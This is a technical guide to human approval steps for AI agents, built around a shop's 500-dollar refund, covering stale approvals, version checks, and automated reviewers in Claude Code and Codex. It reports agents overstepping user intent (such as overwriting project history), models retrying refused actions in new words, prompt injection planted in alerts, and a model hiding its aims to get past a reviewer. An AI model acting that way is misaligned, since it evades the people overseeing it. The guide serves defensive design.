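Someone might want a missing answer to count as approval when the request comes from a security alert. In RuralShield, a model assesses an alert and may recommend containment, such as switching off a compromised part of an application. A person has 15 minutes to approve, and if nobody does, the system takes no action. Ullah and Ahmed cite evidence that a ransomware attack on one healthcare organisation led to longer waits in the emergency departments of neighbouring hospitals. If a small clinic's only technician is asleep, an attack could do a lot of damage in the hours after the 15 minutes pass.

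Expected costs give a rough test. Let *p* be the share of unanswered requests that the approver would have refused, *W* the cost of a wrong action, and *D* the cost of failing to take a right one. Proceeding costs less on average if *pW* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means:

p < D / (D + W)

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop 500 dollars and failing to pay a valid one costs it 10 dollars in goodwill. Proceeding without an answer makes sense only if the team lead would refuse fewer than 2% of the unanswered requests. If wrongly switching off a server costs 5,000 dollars and leaving an attacker in it costs 50,000, proceeding makes sense if the lead would refuse fewer than 91%. These amounts are invented, and *p*, the share the lead would refuse, is hard to estimate because nobody answered these requests. It may well be higher than the usual refusal rate, since rejected code changes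 took much longer to close than accepted ones in the data on agents' pull requests.

The formula also leaves out deliberate abuse. Ullah and Ahmed assume that an attacker may plant instructions for the model in the text of an alert. If the system treated no answer as approval, a false alert overnight might be enough to switch off a clinic's software. They disabled automatic containment in their study. The two approved containments used a disposable target and synthetic alerts, and the system later reversed both, so the study doesn't show which default would do less harm in a real clinic.

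The action can often be split. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists permanently blocking a bank account among the actions that need approval. A bank could let its agent freeze an account for an hour under a rule that a responsible person had approved in advance, and still require a decision for the permanent block. The record should name that rule as the authority for the freeze. If it showed an approval by the person who never answered, nobody could later tell whether that person had made a decision.

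### What to tell the approver and the agent

When a late yes changes no rows, the team lead needs to know that it had no effect. LangGraph silently discards an answer to a finished run, so she could think she had approved a payment. The reply could say: "This request expired on Monday at 5 p.m. The shop has not paid the refund. Do you want to open a new request?" After a double click, she should see that her first yes counted, because an error message might lead her to try again. The shop should also log late answers, because a large number would suggest that the deadline is too short.

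The agent needs an equally exact result. According to Joshi, a bare "denied" invites a model to retry or look for a way around the refusal. The message should state that the action did not happen. It should also identify who or what refused, or state that nobody refused if the request timed out or was cancelled.

| Outcome | Result for the model |
|---|---|
| Rejected | The team lead rejected the 500-dollar refund on order 1182. The shop has paid nothing. Reason: the warranty covers a repair. |
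| Expired | Nobody answered by the deadline, and nobody refused. The shop has paid nothing. Tell the customer that a colleague will follow up. |
| Cancelled | The customer withdrew the complaint before anyone decided. The shop has paid nothing. |

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) returns the approver's reason so that the agent can present it to the user. That is fine when the reason is "the warranty covers a repair", but not when it is "third claim this year, possible fraud". The approval form should have one field for the reason shown to the customer and another for internal notes, and the model should receive only the first.

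Joshi leaves open whether models retry a refused action in different words, and clear wording can't prevent it. The shop's code should therefore compare each new proposal with the requests already rejected in the run. If the model proposes the same refund again without new evidence, the code can return the earlier decision without asking the team lead. If the amount or evidence has changed, she should see the earlier refusal next to the new request. After several refusals, the code can end the run and pass the chat to a colleague.

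## Checking that an approval still fits the situation

An action can be wrong even when the run saves its state, resumes correctly and acts on one valid decision. Suppose the agent asks for approval of the refund at noon. At 12:20 a colleague reads the same complaint, sends the customer 500 dollars by bank transfer and notes this on order 1182. At 1:10 the team lead, who hasn't seen the note, taps "yes". The program finds her approval and sends another 500 dollars through the payment service, so the customer receives 1,000 dollars in total.

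The idempotency key can't prevent this, because the colleague's transfer went through another system and carried no key. Looking for an earlier attempt doesn't help either, since the program never made one. The approval is stale, and three kinds of change can make it so:

| What changes during the wait | Example | Check before paying |
|---|---|---|
| The target | A colleague has already refunded the customer | Is the order still as it was when the agent asked? |
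| The rules or permissions | The team lead has lost her authority to approve refunds | Would the shop allow this refund now? |
| The action | The model has rewritten 500 dollars as 550 | Are these the arguments that she approved? |

Security researchers call the underlying fault "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 benchmark tasks in which agents handle banking, messages, travel and office work. By their own labelling, 56 of the tasks have a step that reads something and a later step that assumes it hasn't changed. The gap between these steps averaged 1.7 seconds in their tests in a messaging environment, but waiting for human approval can extend it to a weekend. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, places only two papers in this category, so most of the tested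 remedies come from databases, web services and infrastructure software.

### Checking the target's version

The program can detect the colleague's change if the order has a version number that rises with every edit. It saves the number, say 14, with the approval request and later pays only if the order is still at version 14. The colleague's note raised it to 15, so the program doesn't pay. The program's own edits also raise the number, which can make every approval look stale. If the program reads version 14 and then marks the order "refund under review", it has to save the new version number after that change.

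HTTP has a standard form of this check. A server can attach a label called an ETag to each copy of a record it sends. A client that wants to change the record returns the ETag in an `If-Match` header, and the server makes the change only if the ETag is still current. Otherwise it responds with status 412, as in the example in *412 Precondition Failed*. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) explains that the check is meant to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client overwrites another's work without having seen it.

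The header works only if the server checks it. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), requires a server to evaluate `If-Match` before it carries out the request. But in reply to a question from Kistler (2025) on the HTTP working group's mailing list, Thomson (2025) agreed that this binds only servers that choose to handle the header. A developer should therefore deliberately send an outdated label and check that the service rejects it. GIG Cymru's *concurrency control*, an API standard from the Welsh health service, also has the server reject requests that omit the header. Some services use their own method. *Update Guarantees*, from the order-fulfilment software vendor fulfillmenttools, describes one in which the client sends the version number inside the update and receives status 409 if the number doesn't match.

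Kubernetes gives every object a `resourceVersion`. Suppose an agent proposes changing a web server's settings, and an engineer approves an hour later. If the agent's program replaces the whole object, it must include the version it read, and Kubernetes returns a 409 error if someone has edited the object since. A partial update, called a patch, skips this check unless the program includes the version.

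Terraform, HashiCorp's software for creating and changing servers from a written description, has a procedure that closely resembles an approval gate. It produces a plan, which a person can read, save to a file and then apply to perform "exactly these actions", in the words of HashiCorp's tutorial. Terraform also keeps a record of the infrastructure, called the state, and gives each new copy of it a higher serial number. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that the plan file contains this number and an identifier for the series of copies. Both must match the latest state exactly when the user applies the plan. If the serial number differs, Terraform stops with an error, shown in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, saying that another operation changed the state after the plan was created.

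This comparison covers only what Terraform has recorded. If an engineer alters a server by hand, the serial number stays the same and the old plan still passes. According to HashiCorp's support pages, Terraform deals with such outside changes on its next run. The shop's check has the same weakness, because order 1182 would still be at version 14 if the colleague had sent the transfer but forgotten the note.

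### Checking and acting in one step

A program that reads the version and then pays has shortened the gap without closing it:

| Step | Program | Colleague | Order version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the order and finds version 14 | | 14 |
| 2 | | Records a bank transfer of 500 dollars | 15 |
| 3 | Pays 500 dollars | | 15 |

Adding another check before step 3 only moves the gap, as a reply in *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, a thread on Temporal's forum, points out. The check and the change have to be atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen between them. Within one database, a conditional update like the one that settles competing answers does this:

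```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunding', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 1182 AND version = 14;
```

Conditional requests over HTTP and updates in Kubernetes rely on the same idea, since the server that makes the change also compares the version.

A payment is harder to protect because the order and the money are in two systems. The payment service has no record of version 14, so attaching the order's ETag to the payment request wouldn't help. *Agentic State Transfer* (2026), a draft proposal for updating web resources, notes that using one resource's ETag as a condition on another is not standard HTTP. The shop can instead run the command above first and pay only if the command changed a row. The screen where colleagues record refunds must then refuse any order marked "refunding". This stops a colleague who uses the screen before sending money, but not one who goes straight to the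 bank's website.

The mark also affects recovery after a crash, because the next process finds the order at version 15 and could treat the program's own mark as someone else's edit. To avoid this, the shop can change the approval record to "executing" and the order to "refunding" in the same transaction, so that a crash leaves both changes or neither. A process that finds "executing" skips the version check and looks for the payment.

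Some services offer no conditional request. An agent that works through a web browser has this problem because it can't freeze the page while the model plans its next click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such agents on pages that changed during this delay. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most 600 dollars, and the price rose from 500 to 700 after the agent had read it. Every agent failed on at least one of three kinds of change: in the layout, in data such as prices, and in steps with a time limit. Agents that selected a button by its identity often coped with a changed layout, while those that clicked at screen coordinates could hit an advertisement that had moved there. Neither method helped when the price changed but the button didn't move.

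Jiang and colleagues propose recording changes to the page while the model plans, then cancelling the click and alerting the user if the page changed. This leaves a gap of about a tenth of a second. Lilienthal and Hong shortened their gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds by combining the two tool calls into one, so the model no longer had to run between them.

Whether the remaining gap matters depends on who causes the changes. If relevant changes occur at random twice an hour, the chance that one falls in a given tenth of a second is about 1 in 18,000. But an attacker who controls the page can time the change, so this estimate doesn't apply to hostile websites.

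When a check fails, the program should stop without retrying, since the same stale approval will fail again. According to the Temporal thread, stopping does not undo earlier effects. If the agent has already told the customer that a refund is on its way, it has to send a correction.

### Checking permissions and rules again

An approver's role can change while a request sits in a queue, even if the order it concerns stays the same. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, therefore advises developers to check permissions inside the function that performs the action. He also argues that approvers must have the right to perform the action themselves. Otherwise, a support employee who isn't allowed to issue a $5,000 refund could get one issued by approving the agent's request.

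Before refunding the armchair, the program should check that the team lead is still allowed to approve refunds of this size, that the agent's account can still issue them, and that the current policy allows this refund. If the old access token has expired, the program also needs a new one, but getting it doesn't replace all of these checks.

Durable execution can reuse an outdated permission check. If a workflow checks permissions in a recorded step before the wait, every replay returns the recorded "authorized", even if an administrator has since withdrawn the permission. The Temporal thread describes this problem and recommends checking permissions in the same step that performs the action. That step can also obtain a short-lived credential valid only for that action. Sample code can lead developers to check too early. Cloudflare's expense example validates the claim before waiting for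 approval. The sample checks only that the amount is positive, which stays true during the wait, but a check of someone's role or remaining budget in the same place could be out of date by the time the answer came.

Strict checking can delay actions that were properly approved. Suppose the team lead approves the refund at 1:10 p.m. and moves to another department at 1:30, but a fault delays the payment until 2:00. The program then has to ask her successor, even though her decision was sound. For a payment, this delay is usually better than relying on approval from someone whose access an administrator may have withdrawn for good reason.

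A policy change, like a software change, requires a choice between the old rules and the new ones. The program can apply that choice only if the approval record includes the version of the policy in force when the agent asked. Terraform is strict about changes to its own components. A log in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file)* (Satish B, 2026) shows that it rejected a saved plan because the current configuration selected different external dependencies.

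### Binding the approval to exact arguments

The shop's program already saves the refund before asking and never lets the model rewrite it. A later bug could break that arrangement without anyone noticing, and a hash gives a cheap second check. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and in practice any change to the text produces a different value. The program uses it as follows:

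1. Before asking, it writes out the action in a fixed form, with the tool, order, amount, currency, recipient and idempotency key.
2. It computes the hash of this text, stores it in the approval record and builds the team lead's message from the same text.
3. Just before paying, it computes the hash again from the arguments it is about to send.
4. If the two values differ, it doesn't pay and reports a fault.

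In Python, the function could look like this:

```python
import hashlib, json

def action_hash(action):
    text = json.dumps(action, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

Sorting the fields prevents false alarms when two programs list them in different orders. Numbers can cause false alarms too, because 500 and 500.0 produce different text. Storing amounts as whole cents avoids this.

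A hash can also miss real changes. If the approved action is "email offer.pdf to the customer", the hash covers only the file's name, so the agent could replace the contents after the approval. The program should hash the contents as well and send that exact copy. The hash also would not change if the developers switched the refund tool from dollars to cents during the wait, so the hashed text should include the tool's version. A hash in an ordinary database table protects only against mistakes, because anyone who can edit both the action and the hash can make them match. To guard against tampering, a separate service can sign the approved text with a key that the agent's process doesn't have.

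The binding does little good if the team lead never saw the arguments. Holloran advises against relying on the model's explanation, since the same model proposed the action and an attacker may have influenced both. He suggests showing the tool's name, its actual arguments and an effect calculated by ordinary code. A reviewer would notice the error in "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" at once, but "I'm processing the customer's refund" would hide it.

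### How often the program has to ask again

Each failed check sends the team lead another question, and the order can change again while she considers it. If relevant changes occur at random at a steady average rate, then:

share of approvals still valid = e^(−changes per hour × wait in hours)

With two relevant changes an hour and a fixed wait of 30 minutes, the exponent is −1 and about 37% of approvals are still valid when they arrive. The program therefore needs about 2.7 requests on average (1 / 0.37) to get a valid one. At 30 minutes each, that takes 82 minutes. One refund in ten needs more than five requests.

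| Wait for each answer | Approvals still valid | Mean number of requests | Mean time to a valid approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 85% | 1.2 | 6 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 2.7 | 82 minutes |
| 1 hour | 14% | 7.4 | 7.4 hours |
| 2 hours | 2% | 55 | 4.5 days |

The extra requests also join the approvers' queue. If all of the shop's 200 refunds an hour followed this pattern, team leads would receive about 540 requests an hour. Each request would then wait longer, and more approvals would go stale.

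The fixed wait gives a somewhat worse result than varied waits would. If waits are exponentially distributed with the same 30-minute mean, half of the approvals are still valid and it takes two requests on average to get a valid one, because quick answers usually arrive before anything changes.

The program can save time by withdrawing a question as soon as the order changes. Kubernetes, for example, can stream changes in its objects to a client. With a fixed 30-minute wait, the program still sends 2.7 questions on average, but the mean time falls from 82 to 52 minutes. The team lead answers only the last question, because the program withdraws the others before she gets to them.

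Changing what the check covers usually saves more. A version number rises even when someone corrects the spelling of the customer's street. Fulfillmenttools warns that background processes can raise it too, and Kubernetes warns that frequent edits to unrelated fields can make it hard to replace an object. Terraform's test is similarly broad. According to *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, it checks only whether the latest state is identical to the saved one. A user in that thread couldn't tell what had changed, and the suggested workaround was to print the old and new plans and compare the text.

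Kubernetes lets a client test chosen values in a patch, and the shop can do the same in its own database:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunding'
WHERE id = 1182 AND refunded_total = 0 AND replacement_sent = false;
```

If only one change in ten affects these facts, the rate falls from two an hour to 0.2, and 90% of approvals survive a 30-minute wait. The Temporal thread recommends this kind of check but warns that too narrow a check will miss real changes. If the shop stores replacement orders in another table and the developer forgets to check it, the customer could receive both a new armchair and the money.

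Approving a range also helps when a value changes often. If the agent is buying a replacement armchair from a supplier whose price changes daily, the team lead can approve any price up to 520 dollars. The approval record then contains the limit, and ordinary code checks the current price against it. If the supplier accepts a price limit, the order should include it too, because the price could rise between the check and the purchase. The limit should be an amount the team lead is willing to spend, since the agent may spend all of it.

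The shop can also shorten the period in which a change can make an approval stale. When the team lead opens the question, the program can read the order again, show her the current facts and save the new version. Only changes during her two-minute review would then matter, and at two changes an hour, 94% of approvals would still be valid. To prevent changes during the review, the program can reserve the order for five minutes when she opens the question. The reservation has to expire automatically, or a team lead who opens the question and walks away would block everyone else's work on the order.

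### The model's outdated context

When the run continues, the model receives the saved conversation, which still contains the order record as it was at noon. The checks above can stop the second payment, but the model may then tell the customer that no refund has gone out, because the only order record in its context shows none.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) measured how well models judge when information has become too old to rely on. The researchers wrote conversations for 76 situations, from stock trading to archive searches, and varied the time before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should look the answer up again or reply from what it already had. The researchers then tested 18 models on the 3,016 cases where the judges clearly agreed. On the study's scale, where random guessing scores 50%, the best model scored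 just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

Timestamps made most models look things up more often, including where people saw no need. The models also made more lookups in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a sign of age. Message count would not help after an approval, because a weekend's wait adds hours but hardly any messages. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

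A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and further training on such cases greatly improved several small open models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, and none of the conversations included a pause for approval. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on a related skill, estimating how long to wait for simulated server jobs of 35 to 55 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved with feedback on earlier rounds, and GPT-5.1 was accurate from the start. The experiment shows that models can plan a short wait when prompted to, but it doesn't test whether they treat old information as less reliable after a long one.

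The shop's code should therefore refresh the context itself before it calls the model again:

| In the saved conversation | What the code should do |
|---|---|
| Order record, stock levels and prices | Read them again and label the earlier results as out of date |
| Customer's messages | Add any that arrived during the wait |
| Date and time | State the current time and how long the run was paused |
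| Refund policy | Add the new text if the version has changed |
| Original complaint and photograph | Keep them as they are |

The new information can go at the end of the conversation, which keeps the earlier text intact for the prompt cache and for later reviewers. In the armchair case, it could read: "It is now 1:10 p.m. This run paused at noon. At 12:20 a colleague sent the customer 500 dollars by bank transfer. The shop has not paid the refund you proposed. The order record from noon is out of date." If the model then proposes a different action, such as a 50-dollar voucher for the trouble, the earlier approval does not cover it.

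## Choosing an approval design and testing it

Saved state, idempotency keys, a shared approval record and checks before payment all take work to build and maintain. If reviewers respond within seconds, an approval step may not need any of them.

### When blocking is enough

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent needs her approval to delete a folder. The request appears in the terminal she is already watching, and she answers in a few seconds. The waiting program runs on her laptop, so it holds no worker, database lock or connection that anyone else needs. If it crashes, she notices and starts the task again. She also remembers what she asked for, and very little can change before she answers. At two relevant changes an hour, 99.4% of approvals are still valid after ten seconds, compared with 37% after half an hour.

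This works only if someone is there to answer. According to *permission modes* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, when a script starts the agent and nobody is at the terminal, current versions deny every call that needs approval unless the developer has chosen another mode, allowed the call in advance or supplied another way to answer.

Several signs show that a system has outgrown blocking approvals:

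- Someone other than the person who started the run has to answer.
- Failures cluster at one age, such as 29 or 230 seconds, and developers keep raising timeouts to make room for slow answers.
- The team postpones releases because a restart would lose the waiting runs.
- Customers who need no approval wait longer when the approvers are at lunch.
- Users turn the gate off, or write rules that allow almost everything.

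The last sign usually means that the agent asks too often, and parking the runs won't fix that.

A program could also wait for 30 seconds and then park the run. In the pattern where half the answers are quick and half are slow, about a fifth would arrive in that time. But the team would have to build and test two paths. Parking every run is usually simpler, and a parked run can still resume within seconds of a quick answer.

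### Alternatives to asking and waiting at every step

| Design | Effect on the wait | What the shop gives up | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park the run | Just as long, but no process stays alive for it | Simple code | The proposal sits in a database during lunch |
| Continue independent work | Overlaps with other work | A simple order of events | The agent looks up whether a replacement is in stock |
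| Approve a plan once | One wait instead of several | A separate look at each step | The team lead approves refund, collection and voucher together |
| Stage the change | Comes just before the last step | Some work, if the answer is no | The refund is ready, and she only has to release it |
| Apply a fixed rule | None for the cases it covers | Judgement in unusual cases | Code pays refunds up to 100 dollars |
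| Use an automated reviewer | Usually seconds | A person who answers for the decision | A second model checks small claims |

Parking is the starting point for any approval that may take longer than a minute or two. The other designs reduce how often a run has to park or how much parking matters. Cloudflare's parked approvals can wait for months, while it says a question sent through the Model Context Protocol typically waits minutes. Its sample code schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24, and each first checks that the request is still waiting.

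Continuing other work helps only if there is enough of it. The support agent may have 20 seconds of useful work left, which makes no difference to a half-hour wait. A coding agent that runs 20 minutes of tests during the same wait would finish in 30 minutes instead of 50. To let the agent keep working, the program can answer the model's refund request at once with "submitted for approval as question 71; the shop has paid nothing", and add the decision to the conversation when it arrives. Without the second half of that message, the model might tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

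Ordinary code, rather than the model, should decide which work may continue. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that lets several streams of one model run at once and read each other's progress. Qwen models used it to follow video, play games and monitor systems without special training. The models could also define their own parallel tasks, but the researchers call this ability "not yet reliable". A model that misjudged which tasks were independent might order the replacement armchair while the refund was still open.

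Approving a plan once saves the most time when a task has several gates. If each answer takes a mean of 30 minutes, approving a refund, a collection and a voucher as one plan would take 30 minutes instead of 90. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source until the user approves the plan. The user can let the agent continue under automatic review, ask to approve each edit, or send the plan back. A plan for the armchair should list the exact actions so that code can compare each later call with the list. If the plan is only to "settle the complaint", the team lead's approval covers almost any action.

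Staging lets the agent do everything except the irreversible part. Programmers already work this way when an agent edits a copy of the code and a person merges it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder is under version control, which lets the user undo the edits, and read-only access if it isn't. The shop could similarly have the agent prepare the refund and the customer's message, so that the team lead reviews the finished result. The shop could also issue a 500-dollar store credit straight away, since it can cancel the credit until the customer spends it.

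Some changes only look reversible. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that alters an installed copy of Prettier, a program that formats code. The change may not appear in the list of edited files. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever she saves a file, the altered copy runs outside the agent's restricted environment.

A fixed rule removes the wait for the cases it covers. Suppose 160 of the shop's 200 hourly refund requests are for 100 dollars or less. At two minutes a review, checking all 200 would keep at least seven people busy full-time. If a rule approves the 160 smaller refunds, the remaining 40 need only two people. The rule also needs a limit per order and per customer, because a dishonest customer could otherwise claim 90 dollars five times.

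An automated reviewer can handle cases that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a photograph shows real damage, but judging these cases makes it harder to protect from manipulation. A reviewer of refund claims has to look at what the customer sent, which could contain instructions aimed at the model. The reviewer in Claude Code doesn't read web pages or files the agent has fetched, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly.

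### What coding agents decide without asking

Coding agents are the clearest example of automated approval in wide use, because their makers publish the rules and some results. Anthropic now starts most Claude Code sessions in auto mode, where a separate model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the change for individual and team subscriptions from 14 August, and the current documentation says it applies to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI's Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. Users can choose Auto-review, which sends eligible requests to a second agent, but OpenAI's *permission modes* recommends starting with user approval.

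| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an ordinary project file | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Edit a file outside the project | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| Run a command that needs the network | Classifier decides | Asks the user |
| Deploy to production | Blocked by default, though a specific request from the user can clear the block | Asks the user if the command needs the network |
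| Use a tool marked as needing a person's answer (Claude Code) or as destructive (Codex) | Asks the user | Asks the user |

A user's own rules can still force an approval prompt in Claude Code. The agent also goes back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. General permission doesn't count as approval. According to Anthropic, if a user says only "you can force-push", overwriting shared code stays blocked because the user must also name the branch.

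The classifier also respects a limit that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". But the limit exists only in the transcript, so it can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to add a fixed rule if they need a guarantee. The shop's 500-dollar threshold belongs in code for the same reason.

Under Auto-review, a destructive call still requires approval, but the second agent can approve it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* makes an exception for Computer Use, in which the agent operates other applications on the screen. The user must still give the agent permission to use an application. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the company uses Auto-review internally and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar internet domain.

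If the Codex reviewer times out or Anthropic's server returns no decision, the action doesn't run.

### Published approval rates

| Decision | Who decided | Published | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts in Claude Code | Users | March 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts in Claude Code | Users | August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans in Claude Code | Users | August 2026 | 61% |
| Requests to act outside the sandbox in Codex, within OpenAI | Automated reviewer | April 2026 | 99.1% |

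The March figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The Codex figure comes from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) and is based on a sample of OpenAI's internal work.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If three commands in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97%. The same product's users reject 39% of plans, which is more informative because it suggests that people do read a question when there is something to think about. However, many of those rejections may be requests to improve the plan, unrelated to danger.

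### The case against frequent prompts

Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding project. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, and approving the command did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped six commands that the classifier allowed. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

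This is a company's study of its own product, and it probably overstates the problem. The testers had no stake in the project, and a developer protecting her own work might read more carefully. The study also measured people answering dozens of routine prompts, a different task from judging one 500-dollar refund. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

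Annoyed users also bypass approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run nearly any program. They therefore argue that frequent prompts make a system less safe.

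In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, Codex carried out 9,280 inside its sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and the other three led to a question for the user. Trębacz and colleagues say the proportions depend on the kind of work and how the team sets up the sandbox.

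Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that most changes no longer need human review because agents can now meet every stated goal of review faster than people can. It would still have people review security-critical code in regulated systems, design decisions with lasting consequences, and changes that depend on requirements the agent hasn't seen.

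### The case for an explicit human decision

An automated reviewer also makes mistakes, and when it wrongly approves an action, no human is asked. In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

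Part of this error comes from reducing interruptions. The classifier first applies a quick filter, then reasons at length about whatever the filter flags. The second step cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic described the result as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Its August announcement, based on a stronger system, still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

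OpenAI's reviewer has similar limits. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

Accuracy is only one reason to have a person decide. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says that a person must make the final decision where law, regulation or ethics is at stake. He adds that the company must name that person and let them refuse without penalty. An approver whose manager complains about every delay doesn't have that freedom. The analyst Fern Halper warns in the same article that people who only check an agent's work may lose the knowledge they need to check it.

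A recorded approval must also come from a person to be useful as evidence. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology company where coding agents act through employees' accounts and the company uses approvals to show that it follows its rules. The name on an approval there doesn't prove that the named person made the decision. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to use the team lead's login. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved.

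The two positions mostly concern different actions. The evidence against prompts comes from long series of small, routine questions. Anthropic replaced those questions by default but still wants users to review high-stakes production changes. OpenAI goes further and lets its reviewer approve high-risk actions, but not critical-risk ones, if the user has given enough authorisation. For the shop, the evidence supports an automatic rule for small refunds and a human decision on the 500-dollar one, even if that decision takes until Monday. Fewer small questions should also leave the team lead more attention for the large ones. The hard part is setting the threshold, because every action below it goes ahead without human review.

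People who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed people who use coding agents about how they check code and approve actions. The survey had 203 respondents, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

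The shop can measure its approvers' attention the way Anthropic did. It can occasionally insert a refund request with an obvious fault, such as a photograph of a different product, and make sure no refund is paid if someone approves it. If team leads approve most of these requests, a longer deadline won't improve their decisions, and the shop should instead send them fewer requests or show the evidence more clearly.

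### An acceptance test

The following tests check the software that handles the approver's decision. The team should run them on a copy of the system with the same software versions as production. The team also needs a test payment service that counts refunds independently of the agent's records.

Some of the faults depend on timing. To test a double answer, the test service should take ten seconds to make a payment, so that the second answer arrives while the first payment is in progress. The team should repeat this test many times. To test a crash just after a payment, the service can make the payment, withhold its response and signal a script to kill the agent's process. The overnight test should last a real night, since a simulated clock won't make access tokens or cloud sessions expire.

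Unless a row says otherwise, each test starts with one open request for the 500-dollar refund.

| Action | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the process while it waits, then answer yes | Another process resumes the run and pays once | The yes has no effect, or the team lead gets the same question again |
| Release code that renames the refund tool, then answer yes | The run pays the approved amount, or stops without paying and alerts a developer | The amount changes, or the run stays stuck without an alert |
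| Send a yes and a no at the same moment, then repeat the test with two yeses | One decision on record, at most one refund, and both approvers see the recorded decision | Two refunds, or a refund although the record shows a no |
| Answer yes after the deadline | No refund, and the approver learns that the request has expired | The shop pays, or the approver sees a confirmation |
| Record a 500-dollar bank transfer on the order, then answer yes | No second payment, and the model receives the updated order | The customer has 1,000 dollars, or the agent says that no refund has gone out |
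| Answer yes, then kill the process just after the service pays | The next process finds the payment and records it | A second refund, or an order that still shows as unpaid |
| Leave 500 requests open overnight, then answer half of them | Other customers get replies at normal speed, the answered runs finish, and the rest expire on time | Long queues while processors are idle, "too many clients" errors, rejected tokens, or requests that never close |
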